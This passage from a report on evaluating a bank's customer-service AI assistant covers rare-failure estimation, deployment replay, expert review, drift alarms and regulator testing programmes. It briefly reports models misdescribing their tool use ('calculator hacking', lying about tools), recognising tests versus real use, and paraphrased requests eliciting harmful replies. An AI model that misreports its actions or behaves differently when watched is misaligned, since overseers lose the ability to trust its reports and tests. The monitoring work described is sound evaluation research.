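Those judges were weaker than the hypothetical bank's judge, and no method worked well on the biology questions. But the bank could make the same mistake if an update gave the assistant a warmer tone and the judge began scoring warmer answers as more accurate.

### Can the bank estimate rare failures with fewer tests?

Marking 30,000 conversations to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 is expensive, and customers may write millions of messages a year. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from smaller samples, though each method relies on an assumption in place of some of the missing observations.

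A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so a message that gets a safe reply once may get a bad one later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how often each test message leads to a failure, either by sending it repeatedly or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to a harmful answer. Plotted on a suitable scale, the failure rates of the ten riskiest messages lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to predict the failure rate of the worst message in a much larger set.

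Researchers at Anthropic tested this, mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 messages to predict the risk of misuse among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but the bank still wouldn't know whether to expect 20 bad answers a month or 200. Most of the tests measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful reply. The method also assumes that real messages come from the same mix as the test messages.

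Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of rare failures by making them more common. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its harmful replies, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

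The researchers also showed that a single reply can be misleading. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its single most likely reply. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. A simple paraphrase of a question about spreading xenophobia raised one model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

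This second result limits what the bank can learn from the method. The method estimates the risk for one exact message, so the bank would still need to know how customers phrase things. It also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which the bank does not have, and a reliable judge of harm. But the bank's vendor could use the method, and the bank could ask for the results.

Other methods have similar requirements. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't involve creating an unsafe version of the model. It starts many replies from the original model and repeatedly shifts computing effort towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in failure. But identifying those replies requires access to the model's internal activity.

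These methods can also be wrong in different directions. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods found no examples and returned zero, while another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that the best choice depends on which error is worse. A bank worried about a catastrophic mistake might prefer an estimate that is too high, although it would spend more on investigating false alarms. Their experiments used very small models, so they do not show which method would work best on a commercial one.

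The bank can avoid the problem for some failures by adding ordinary software that blocks them. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that testing alone would need about three billion clean runs to show that a program fails less than once in a billion. Mathematical analysis of the program's code can greatly reduce that number by covering whole groups of inputs at once. The bank could use such analysis on a short program that rejects payment plans outside its limits, but it has no equivalent for a language model's advice to a grieving customer.

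### When is the evidence strong enough to act?

A 95% upper bound accounts only for chance in which cases the bank happened to test, so it doesn't justify being 95% confident in launching the assistant. The committee also has to consider whether the cases were realistic, the markers were right, and the test measured what matters.

Srivastava and Sah try to bring all of this together. They use the term "evaluability gap" for the situation in which an organisation has too little evidence to make an important decision about an AI system with confidence. In symbols, their rule of acting only above a threshold of confidence is:

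take action D only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

D is the decision, E the evidence and τ the threshold set beforehand. They also list six properties that the evidence needs.

| Property | What it means | For the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The organisation can see the outcomes that matter | The bank keeps transcripts and learns who later missed a payment |
| Attributability | It can separate the AI's effect from other causes | A random half of customers get the assistant and the rest get staff |
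| Intervenability | It can change, restrict or stop the system | A manager can send hardship conversations to staff |
| Verifiability | An independent person can check the evidence and repeat the analysis | Auditors can re-mark the sample |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches how often it proves right | About 90% of the decisions made with 90% confidence turn out well |
| Temporal validity | The evidence still applies | The marks come from the current model and policy |

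The list shows why the two hospitals described earlier were in such different positions, even though both reported 94% accuracy. One had only that figure, and testing another 30,000 cases would not have given it a comparison group or a record of when doctors overruled the model.

Srivastava and Sah also separate the decision to let a system operate from the decision to keep paying for it. The bank might have good evidence that its assistant is safe and none that it saves money. This distinction could help a committee whose members disagree because some worry about harm and others about cost.

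The confidence score is the weakest part of the framework. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the framework is conceptual, that nobody has tested it against the results of real decisions, and that it does not explain how to combine evidence about risk, fairness and value into one score. They also leave open what to do when someone has an interest in manipulating the evidence.

Proponents of this approach consider calibration its most distinctive property, but calibration is especially hard to check. Two organisations could both report 95% confidence when one is right 95% of the time and the other only 65%. A weather forecaster can discover such a difference because each day provides another outcome to check. A bank might approve only a dozen AI systems a year, and it would take hundreds of decisions to tell a committee that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.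 By then, the committee would have different members. The bank would also need to agree on what counts as a right decision, since a sensible launch can turn out badly.

The threshold is easier to justify than the score. If the committee treats confidence as the probability that the assistant is good enough, it can calculate the threshold from the harm each wrong decision would do. Suppose launching a bad assistant would do four times as much harm as holding back a good one. At a confidence of c, the expected harm is 4 × (1 − c) from launching and 1 × c from waiting, so launching has the lower expected harm when c is above 0.8. Members may disagree about the ratio, but they can then argue about harm instead of a number with no obvious meaning. Srivastava and Sah do not define confidence as a probability about the world, so this is only one way to apply their rule.

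The rule also needs a default for when no option passes its threshold. Suppose the assistant is already running, and the committee is 60% confident that it should continue and 40% confident that it should stop. If each action requires 80% confidence, the rule supports neither, but the assistant will keep talking to customers until someone intervenes. The committee should therefore decide in advance what happens while it waits for better evidence. For example, the assistant could continue to answer questions about balances while staff handle every conversation about hardship.

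## What evidence can be gathered once a system is live?

The bank can learn much more about the assistant by watching it handle real customers. To limit how many customers are at risk early on, a careful bank would first run the assistant without showing customers its replies, then release it to a few people, then compare it with staff. After the full launch, the bank would keep reviewing samples, watching for changes, collecting complaints and finding out what happened to customers later.

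### Running silently beside staff

In a silent trial, or shadow trial, staff answer customers as usual while the assistant drafts replies that nobody sends. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, lists such trials among the last steps before a health product's broad release.

The bank would see how both the assistant and its staff handle the same real messages.

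However, customers never respond to the assistant's drafts. If a draft asks whether anything has changed at home, the bank doesn't find out how the customer would have answered. The trial therefore tests single replies much better than whole conversations.

In a silent trial, the bank has to pay for both the model and the staff, and someone has to mark both sets of replies. At ten minutes per reply, marking 400 pairs takes about 133 hours. The assistant also needs read-only access to account records, or the trial could change a customer's repayments.

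### Replaying real conversations

After launch, the bank can use stored conversations to test each update. OpenAI described an early version of this method in December 2025 and published fuller results in 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how it works:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations.
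2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use a model judge to count how often the new replies contain each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real replies and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. For prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. The median forecast of a rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

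Replay did less well when compared with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay's predictions were closer on 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. They were closer on eight of the 11 categories that changed substantially, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. The bank should therefore treat a large predicted change as a reason to read the replies, and be careful about relying on the exact figure.

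Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix. They finalized their forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the method after the model's release.

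Replay seems to solve much of the problem of models recognising tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests.

OpenAI warns that its experiments could not measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. They also covered only the next reply and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Agents are harder to test because the new model may try to use tools whose contents have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI's researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original files and past responses, a model judge could no longer tell simulated runs from real ones.

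The bank could replay 5,000 of last month's conversations with the new version before accepting a vendor's update, provided it had also stored the account details and hardship policy as they stood at the time. The test should include many opening messages. If the old assistant mentioned debt advice in its second reply and the new version takes over at the fifth, the new version need not mention it again, so the test would not show whether it would have raised debt advice unprompted.

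Organisations without their own logs can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used conversations that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, but errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents, which rarely appear in these old chats. The chats probably include few people in arrears, too.

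### Releasing to a few customers and comparing at random

A release to 1% of customers would give the assistant about 2,000 conversations a month. The bank would see for the first time how people respond to it, and any fault would reach far fewer of them than in a full release. The bank should choose these customers at random, because volunteers are likely to be comfortable with chatbots. It also needs a quick way to switch them all back to staff.

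A small release can miss rare failures. If the assistant makes a certain mistake once in every 1,000 conversations, there is a 14% chance that it won't happen in the first 2,000. If it does happen, someone still has to notice it. The bank also has to make each stage long enough for harm to appear. If customers tend to miss their first payment four weeks after a bad conversation, a bank that expands the release every week will reach everyone before it sees the harm.

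Even a problem-free release doesn't show that the assistant helps. If missed payments fall, lower interest rates might be the cause. A randomised comparison assigns customers by lottery to either the assistant or staff, so that outside events affect both groups alike.

The bank should assign customers rather than conversations to groups, since the same person may write several times. It should also count everyone in their original group, including customers who give up on the assistant and ask for a person. Leaving them out would remove many of the assistant's failures from its results.

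Such comparisons need a lot of people. Suppose that 30% of customers served by staff miss a payment within three months, and that the assistant would reduce this to 28%. The bank would need about 8,100 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison would provide little evidence of why the assistant did better. And if the assistant takes half of the customers, staff have more time for the others, so the results may not hold when staff see only the hardest cases.

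### Expert review, and reviewers who agree too readily

Debt advisers can notice faults that outcome figures would not explain, such as an accurate reply that is too complicated to use. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues assess health AI separately for accuracy, safety and usefulness for this reason. They consider expert review more realistic than their other two methods, automatic grading and multiple-choice tests, but harder to repeat on a large scale.

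Experts often disagree. Montgomery-Taylor's team says that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more, and that this variation existed long before AI. If the bank uses different markers each month, a drop in quality might only mean that February's markers were stricter. The bank can check by having February's markers re-mark 50 of January's conversations.

The bank needs two samples of conversations. A random sample shows how often failures happen. A targeted sample, drawn from complaints, very long conversations and customers who suddenly stopped replying, finds more failures for the same effort. The targeted sample can't show how common failures are, because the bank chose conversations that seemed likely to contain them.

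Reviewers who approve the assistant's payment plans may stop reading them carefully, a tendency known as automation bias. A low rejection rate could therefore mean either that the plans are good or that reviewers are missing problems.

The bank could estimate how many faulty plans reviewers miss by planting faulty plans among the real ones. Suppose reviewers reject 3% of real plans and catch 60 of 100 planted faults. If real faults are equally easy to spot and reviewers never reject a good plan, the 3% they reject is 60% of the faulty plans. So 5% of the assistant's plans are faulty, and reviewers miss the other 2%. Software must remove the planted plans before they reach a customer. The bank could also have reviewers write their own plan for a random share of cases before they see the assistant's. This takes longer, but the assistant's suggestion can't influence what they write.

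Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should measure the risk from the person and the AI together, because human behaviour makes it hard to judge the AI alone. The 2% matters most to the bank's customers, but engineers need to know about the 5%.

### Automatic grading, and finding what nobody looked for

A model judge marks only the faults that someone thought to define, even if the bank corrects the judge's totals with human marks. For example, a judge that checks for debt advice won't reveal whether customers have started asking the assistant about gambling debts.

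Anthropic built Clio for this kind of discovery. The tool uses language models to describe what people do with Claude without anyone reading the conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio then discards groups that contain too few people or still reveal something private, and arranges the rest from broad subjects to narrow ones.

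Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio placed 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so the bank could analyse a month's conversations for about $100 at 2024 prices.

Clio found networks of accounts that were using Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety filters, which wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

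Because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, it isn't useful for finding rare but serious failures. It also can't show what people did after their conversations. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off some privacy protections and lets a small number of staff trace results to individual accounts.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of conversations, especially when they wanted legal or financial guidance. But the results depended heavily on how researchers worded their questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Some questions that worked on public chats produced misleading categories on real ones. Anthropic also found the programme slow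 and expensive to run.

Researchers disagree about whether such protections are strong enough. Auditors from Imperial College London could not identify any users from the data in Anthropic's programme. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations and found that Clio could leak private details despite its layered protections.

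They favour formal guarantees, which *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides through differential privacy. This technique adds a measured amount of randomness so that the published results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Google used Urania to study requests for AI-generated images in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), partly because it doesn't depend on a model removing every private detail. But the randomness can hide small groups, which may be the customers the bank most wants to protect.

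The bank could remove names and account numbers from conversations that its own staff read, record who opens each transcript, and delete transcripts on a fixed date. It should use tools like Clio only to explore large volumes of conversations, and consider formal privacy guarantees before publishing results or sharing them with its vendor.

### What does a drift alarm show?

A drift alarm is a warning that goes off when the system's inputs or outputs differ too much from an earlier period. It is cheap because nobody has to mark any answers. Banks have long used a measure called the population stability index to check whether new loan applicants resemble those for whom they built a credit model. The index is:

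PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of cases in category i in the earlier period, aᵢ is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. In an earlier example, rising interest rates changed the mix of routine and hardship questions put to the assistant from 90/10 to 60/40.

| | Share before | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 0.90 | 0.60 | (−0.30) × ln(0.667) = 0.12 |
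| Hardship questions | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 × ln(4) = 0.42 |
| Total | | | 0.54 |

By convention, a value above 0.25 signals a large shift, so this result triggers an alarm. The alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not that the answers have got worse. In the example, the overall error rate rose from 3.8% to 9.2% because the assistant was much worse at hardship questions. If it had answered both kinds equally well, the error rate would not have changed, but the index would still be 0.54. The index would also be 0.54 if the mix changed back from 60/40 to 90/10, although errors would then fall. If an update made the assistant worse while customers asked the same questions as before, the index would be zero.

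The conventional alarm level of 0.25 can also be far too high. The assistant exceeds the committee's 5% error limit once hardship questions make up more than one-sixth of conversations, when the index is only 0.04. The index doesn't reach 0.25 until they make up about 29%, when the error rate is already above 7%. The bank should therefore work out which change in the mix would break its limit, and set the alarm at that point.

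A more sensitive alarm needs more data. If the bank sorted 200 conversations a day into 20 topics, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.1, and an alarm set at 0.04 would go off almost daily. If it instead sorted a full day's conversations into two topics, chance would hardly affect the index. When the alarm goes off, staff should mark a fresh sample from the topics that grew.

### What complaints leave out

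Complaints and staff reports can reveal severe failures that nobody thought to test for, and they cost little to collect. But most people who get a bad answer don't report it. Some don't know that the answer was wrong, and a customer wrongly told that they owe nothing may be too pleased to question it.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners expect most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Sharing information about incidents between organisations is also difficult. Public databases use different criteria, and practitioners complained that collection depends heavily on news coverage. Companies have little incentive to report their own failures.

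The bank can therefore infer little about the failure rate from a count of complaints unless it knows what share of affected customers complain. It can estimate that share from its random sample. Suppose reviewers find 100 customers in the sample who got wrong information, and only two of them complained. If the bank received 40 such complaints that month, it would estimate that about 2,000 customers were affected. This estimate is very rough because it relies on only two complainants, but it would stop the committee from assuming that there were only 40 failures.

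### When the outcome arrives late or never

The best evidence of whether the assistant helped is what happened to the customer, such as whether they kept up the payments, lost their home or got help from a debt charity. These outcomes can take months to appear, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model.

While it waits for the final outcome, the bank can use early signs, such as whether the customer made the first payment. It should later check how well these signs predicted that outcome, because a customer might make the first payment by skipping a meal or borrowing from a relative, and then miss the next three.

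Some outcomes can't be observed because of what the system did. If the assistant refuses someone a payment holiday, the bank can't find out whether a holiday would have helped that person. When two options are reasonable and within policy, the bank could choose between them at random and compare the results. It shouldn't randomise help that a customer is entitled to.

Other outcomes stay unknown because people don't respond. Suppose the bank phones 500 customers to ask whether they understood their options, and 90% of the 300 who answer understood. Any number of the other 200 might have understood too, so the true share of all 500 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Trying to reach those 200 again would narrow that range more than phoning another 500 people with the same response rate.

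Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating audits of live systems as a statistical problem. An auditor would keep estimating the risk that the system is breaking a requirement, and intervene when that risk passes a set level. Suppose the bank requires the assistant to give correct information to at least 95% of vulnerable customers, and finds that 186 of a random sample of 200 (93%) received it. If the bank had no earlier evidence about the rate, there would be about a 92% chance that the assistant was breaking the requirement. A bank that had decided to intervene at 80% would now do so.

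This position paper proposes a direction for research but does not test the whole approach. Its statistics depend on people first agreeing on what counts as a breach, which Vadlamani's team considers especially hard for safety. The team recommends several kinds of auditor, because a company's own staff can inspect the system's workings, while outside researchers and users may see failures that never occur in the company's tests.

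### What practitioners find difficult

The report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is the broadest survey of these problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American government's standards and measurement institute (NIST), held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The researchers sorted monitoring into six categories and listed the gaps (neglected areas) and barriers (known obstacles).

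| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few systematic comparisons of models; no agreed baselines; drift is hard to detect; good ground truth is scarce; long-term tracking is laborious |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Logs are scattered across several systems; some costs are hidden |
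| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little is known about who users are, what they want and how AI changes their behaviour; usage data goes unused; feedback is a burden to collect |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service; policies are complicated and keep changing |
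| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs miss harms spread across many people; open models are hard to track |

Other problems affect every category. There are no trusted standards for monitoring, methods that suit one use may not suit another, and results vary because models vary. Organisations share little information and can't see inside vendors' models. Technology changes quickly, and human review is hard to expand as fast. Competition discourages caution and openness, while money, computing power and qualified staff are limited. Participants also disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor a system, how often, and who should fix any problems found.

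The workshops gave a larger share of attention to human factors, and a smaller share to security, than the published papers did. Rao and colleagues think the difference in human factors could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. The bank would make the same mistake if it closely tracked attacks on its assistant but never asked whether customers understood it.

The report lists difficulties but doesn't measure how common or serious each one is. Its quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the workshops. It puts total attendance at over 250, but its figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. It also offers few solutions, though many participants wanted practical guidance.

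### Is it fair to learn from customers' mistakes and losses?

Gathering evidence from a live system is ethically troubling because the bank learns about some failures only after they have hurt someone. Customers in arrears are also poorly placed to refuse to take part. A customer who uses the assistant because the alternative is 40 minutes on hold has hardly given free consent to an experiment.

But refusing to experiment can also harm people if staff make more mistakes than the assistant. Choosing between them at random is defensible while the bank has good reason to be unsure which is better. It becomes much harder to defend once the results clearly favour one, so the bank should decide in advance when it will check the results and what would make it stop the trial.

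The bank can also reduce the harm. It should learn what it can from silent trials, start with questions where mistakes are easy to correct, and have staff handle customers at risk of losing their homes until it has good evidence. It should tell customers that they are talking to an AI system on trial and make it easy to reach a person without losing their place in the queue. Some of these precautions make the evidence less complete. A trial that leaves out the most vulnerable customers can't show that the assistant is safe for them, so the bank would need a separate, closely supervised trial before offering them the assistant more widely.

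Finding a failure also creates a duty to people outside the sample. Suppose reviewers check 400 of the month's 20,000 conversations with customers who can't make a payment, and find that 20 got wrong information. The bank can phone those 20, but about 1,000 customers probably got wrong information, and it doesn't know who most of them are. It could use a model judge to search for them, though the judge would miss some. Sending a correction to all 20,000 would reach the rest, but it would confuse people who already had the right information. If the mistake could make someone lose their home, the bank should send the correction and pay for any losses its wrong advice has already caused.

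## What have outside trials of real deployments found?

The bank could gather all this evidence itself, but its customers and regulator would then have to trust the bank's assessment of its own work. In several programmes, regulators or specialist testers have examined AI systems that firms already use or are about to launch. So far, they have published more about how to test such systems than about how often the systems fail.

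### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The programme closest to the bank's situation is AI Live Testing, which the FCA set up after its consultation on stalled proofs of concept. Firms test an AI system in real conditions, with advice from the regulator and from the testing company Advai. Towers lists three phases: discovery, framework validation, and AI system testing, which includes a shared evaluation. The bank would presumably explain what its assistant does and whom it might harm, decide how to judge it, and then test it.

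| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |
| Uses include | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, help with spending and saving | Support for investment decisions, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, detecting money laundering, identity checks |

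Scottish Widows is in both groups, so 14 firms fill the 15 places. The FCA (2025) listed the firms and the uses separately when it announced the first group, and it did the same for the second, so outsiders can't tell from the announcements which firm is testing a debt tool like the bank's.

The FCA (2026) expects testing to finish by the end of 2026 and plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the public will not know how many faults the testing found, whether any firm withdrew its system, or whether customers were better off. The evaluation would be most useful to other firms if it compared each system's test results with its results among real customers, so that readers could see which tests had predicted live behaviour. It should also count the firms that changed or abandoned their systems because of what they learned.

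Even if none of the 14 firms had a serious failure, the failure rate among similar firms could plausibly be as high as about 19%, by the same calculation as for clean test conversations. That calculation assumes the 14 are a random sample of firms, which they aren't.

The programme also helps the firms it observes. If their systems do well, the cause might be the firms' own skill, the advice from the FCA and Advai, or the extra care firms took because a regulator was watching. A bank that launched a similar assistant without this help might get worse results. To measure the effect of the help, the FCA would need to compare participants with similar firms that applied but were not accepted.

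Towers explains that the FCA also wants to learn how to turn principles into safe outcomes, and to work with firms towards agreement on how to do it. This is a sensible use of a small programme, because 14 detailed cases can reveal problems that a survey of 1,000 firms would miss. But the participants may then influence what the regulator considers good practice for everyone else, and a credit union with 12 employees might not be able to afford a test that Barclays can.

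### The good and poor practice of October 2026

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial regulators, criticised the FCA and others for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, covering existing consumer protection rules and the level of assurance expected of senior managers when AI could cause harm.

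The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws them from talks with industry, supervision of firms, and programmes that include AI Live Testing. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies three main subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (keeping important services running when something breaks).

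Inspections provide stronger evidence than volunteered examples, because a supervisor can find faults that a firm would rather hide, whereas firms that volunteer examples choose what to report. The FCA had also invited examples through an online survey. An example of good practice shows how at least one firm works, but not that its customers fare better as a result. If the bank copied another firm's monthly review of transcripts, it would still have to check whether its own reviewers caught the replies that left out debt advice.

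Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples of good and poor practice and prepare evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) says the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. Both views can be right, because a firm can learn from an example and still not know how much testing would protect its head of collections from personal liability.

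The examples don't add to the rules, but firms have reasons to take them seriously. Ropes & Gray predicted in May that they would influence the questions supervisors ask. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 financial companies. That number doesn't show what share of firms have such failings or how many customers were harmed. Law firms earn money from clients who worry about enforcement, but a financial firm that ignored a published list of poor practices would still be taking an obvious risk.

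Ropes & Gray suggests that firms prepare an evidence pack for supervisors containing 12 kinds of document. Most of them, such as an inventory of AI uses, governance approvals and committee minutes, record controls. Only a few, such as model tests and logs of how the firm fixed problems, are likely to contain evidence of how a system behaved. The bank should put last month's failure rate for vulnerable customers at the front of the pack, along with the number of conversations used to calculate it.

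### What firms learn about their suppliers

*FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that one of the October paper's warnings was about relying too heavily on a supplier. A bank that does so might accept the supplier's test results in place of its own, or be unable to serve customers if the supplier's model stopped working.

Better testing helps only with the first. For the second, the bank needs a realistic plan for running without the model. At ten minutes each, the 200,000 monthly conversations would take staff about 33,000 hours, the work of roughly 240 full-time employees. The bank is unlikely to keep that many people in reserve. But about 24 people could handle the 20,000 conversations with customers who can't make a payment, and the bank could show everyone else a page with balances and opening hours. An afternoon's rehearsal would show whether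 the plan works.

Many firms outside AI Live Testing also have problems with suppliers. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the FCA engaged with about 140 financial firms during 2025 and found that they struggled to judge whether suppliers' AI activities fitted their own approach to risk. Ropes & Gray says that about a third of AI uses in finance involve a third party, and that some firms have held back from tools that make automated decisions about customers because they were unsure who would be responsible for the tools' mistakes.

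The 140 firms are a broader group than the 14 in AI Live Testing. They could describe their difficulties with suppliers, but a live test can show whether those difficulties led to wrong answers.

### Singapore's pairing of firms with testers

In February 2025, Singapore's IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The testers examined whole applications in settings such as banking and healthcare. The foundation published the pilot's main report in May 2025.

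According to the report, testers had to spend time working out which risks mattered in each use. Organisations rarely had suitable test data, so people had to create it, often with the help of AI. Testers needed AI models to judge large numbers of replies, but these judges needed careful design and checks by people.

The pilot's other main lesson was to test the steps inside an application as well as its final output. Suppose the bank's assistant gives a customer the wrong conditions for a payment holiday. If testers can see which document the system retrieved, they can tell whether it found an old policy, which calls for a change to the document store, or misread the current one, which calls for a change to the model or its instructions. This would help the many practitioners who found it difficult to work out from a bad score what to fix.

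These lessons are about how to test, and they don't show how often the applications failed or whether customers and patients had fewer problems afterwards. The organisers also hoped to encourage a market for AI testing, and the testing companies had an interest in showing that their services were useful. Still, the lessons about poor data and unreliable judges are credible, because they make testing look harder and more expensive, which doesn't help the companies sell it.

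Singapore followed the pilot with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. IMDA's starter kit for testing applications also builds on the pilot.

### Comparing three kinds of test on one application

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which began in 2024, addresses a question that the British and Singaporean programmes leave open: how much does the result depend on who does the testing? It examines the same application in three ways:

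- **Model testing** uses prepared prompts to check whether the application does what its developer says it does.
- **Red-teaming** has people try to make the application break its rules.
- **Field testing** has ordinary people use it as they normally would.

For its pilot, NIST chose everyday tasks with clear rules. In one, an application had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot. The others involved planning meals and giving travel information. Assessors mark the conversations, and participants answer questions about their experience, so researchers can compare what happened with what users noticed.

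The design would suit the bank. Suppose its assistant must never propose a plan to a customer before mentioning debt advice, and it breaks this rule in 1% of prepared conversations, 30% of red-team conversations and 4% of conversations with ordinary people. The prepared test would then understate the problem by a factor of four. The red-team figure would also be a poor forecast, since few customers set out to trick the assistant, but engineers could use those conversations to learn which arguments get it to break the rule. If the bank ran all three tests on several versions of the assistant, it could check whether the cheap prepared test at least ranked them in the right order.

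ARIA's pilot mainly tested NIST's own methods, using applications that teams had volunteered. The setting was also artificial. A tester who learns the end of a television series from a chatbot loses very little, so they have less reason to panic, argue or hide something than a customer who might lose their home. The pilot is therefore better evidence about how to compare tests than about how deployed systems behave.

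### A field study in Nairobi's clinics

A much larger test with real users comes from medicine. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied a tool at 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. (This is separate from the 16-clinic Kenyan trial mentioned earlier.) The tool used an OpenAI model to check clinicians' notes during visits and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found.

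The study covered 39,849 visits, with clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed the records of a random sample of these visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

Patients' reports were less conclusive. In the group whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. By the formula used earlier for comparing two versions, a study would need about 24,000 patients' reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and this study had fewer than 40,000 visits in total. It therefore shows that clinicians' recorded decisions were better, but not whether patients recovered more often.

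Penda also had to coach clinicians and track their responses to get them to act on more of the warnings. A silent trial of the same model would have missed this, because the accuracy of the warnings doesn't depend on whether anyone follows them. The bank would have the same problem if a reviewer saw that a payment plan looked wrong and approved it anyway.

Penda and OpenAI staff ran the study, so it was less independent than its use of outside reviewers might suggest. The reviewers worked from written records, so if the tool's reminders led clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the apparent improvement might be in the notes instead of the care. But the random assignment makes this stronger evidence of a system's effect than anything the FCA or Singapore has published. The researchers also reported the inconclusive patient results alongside the good ones.

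### Why the participants may not be typical

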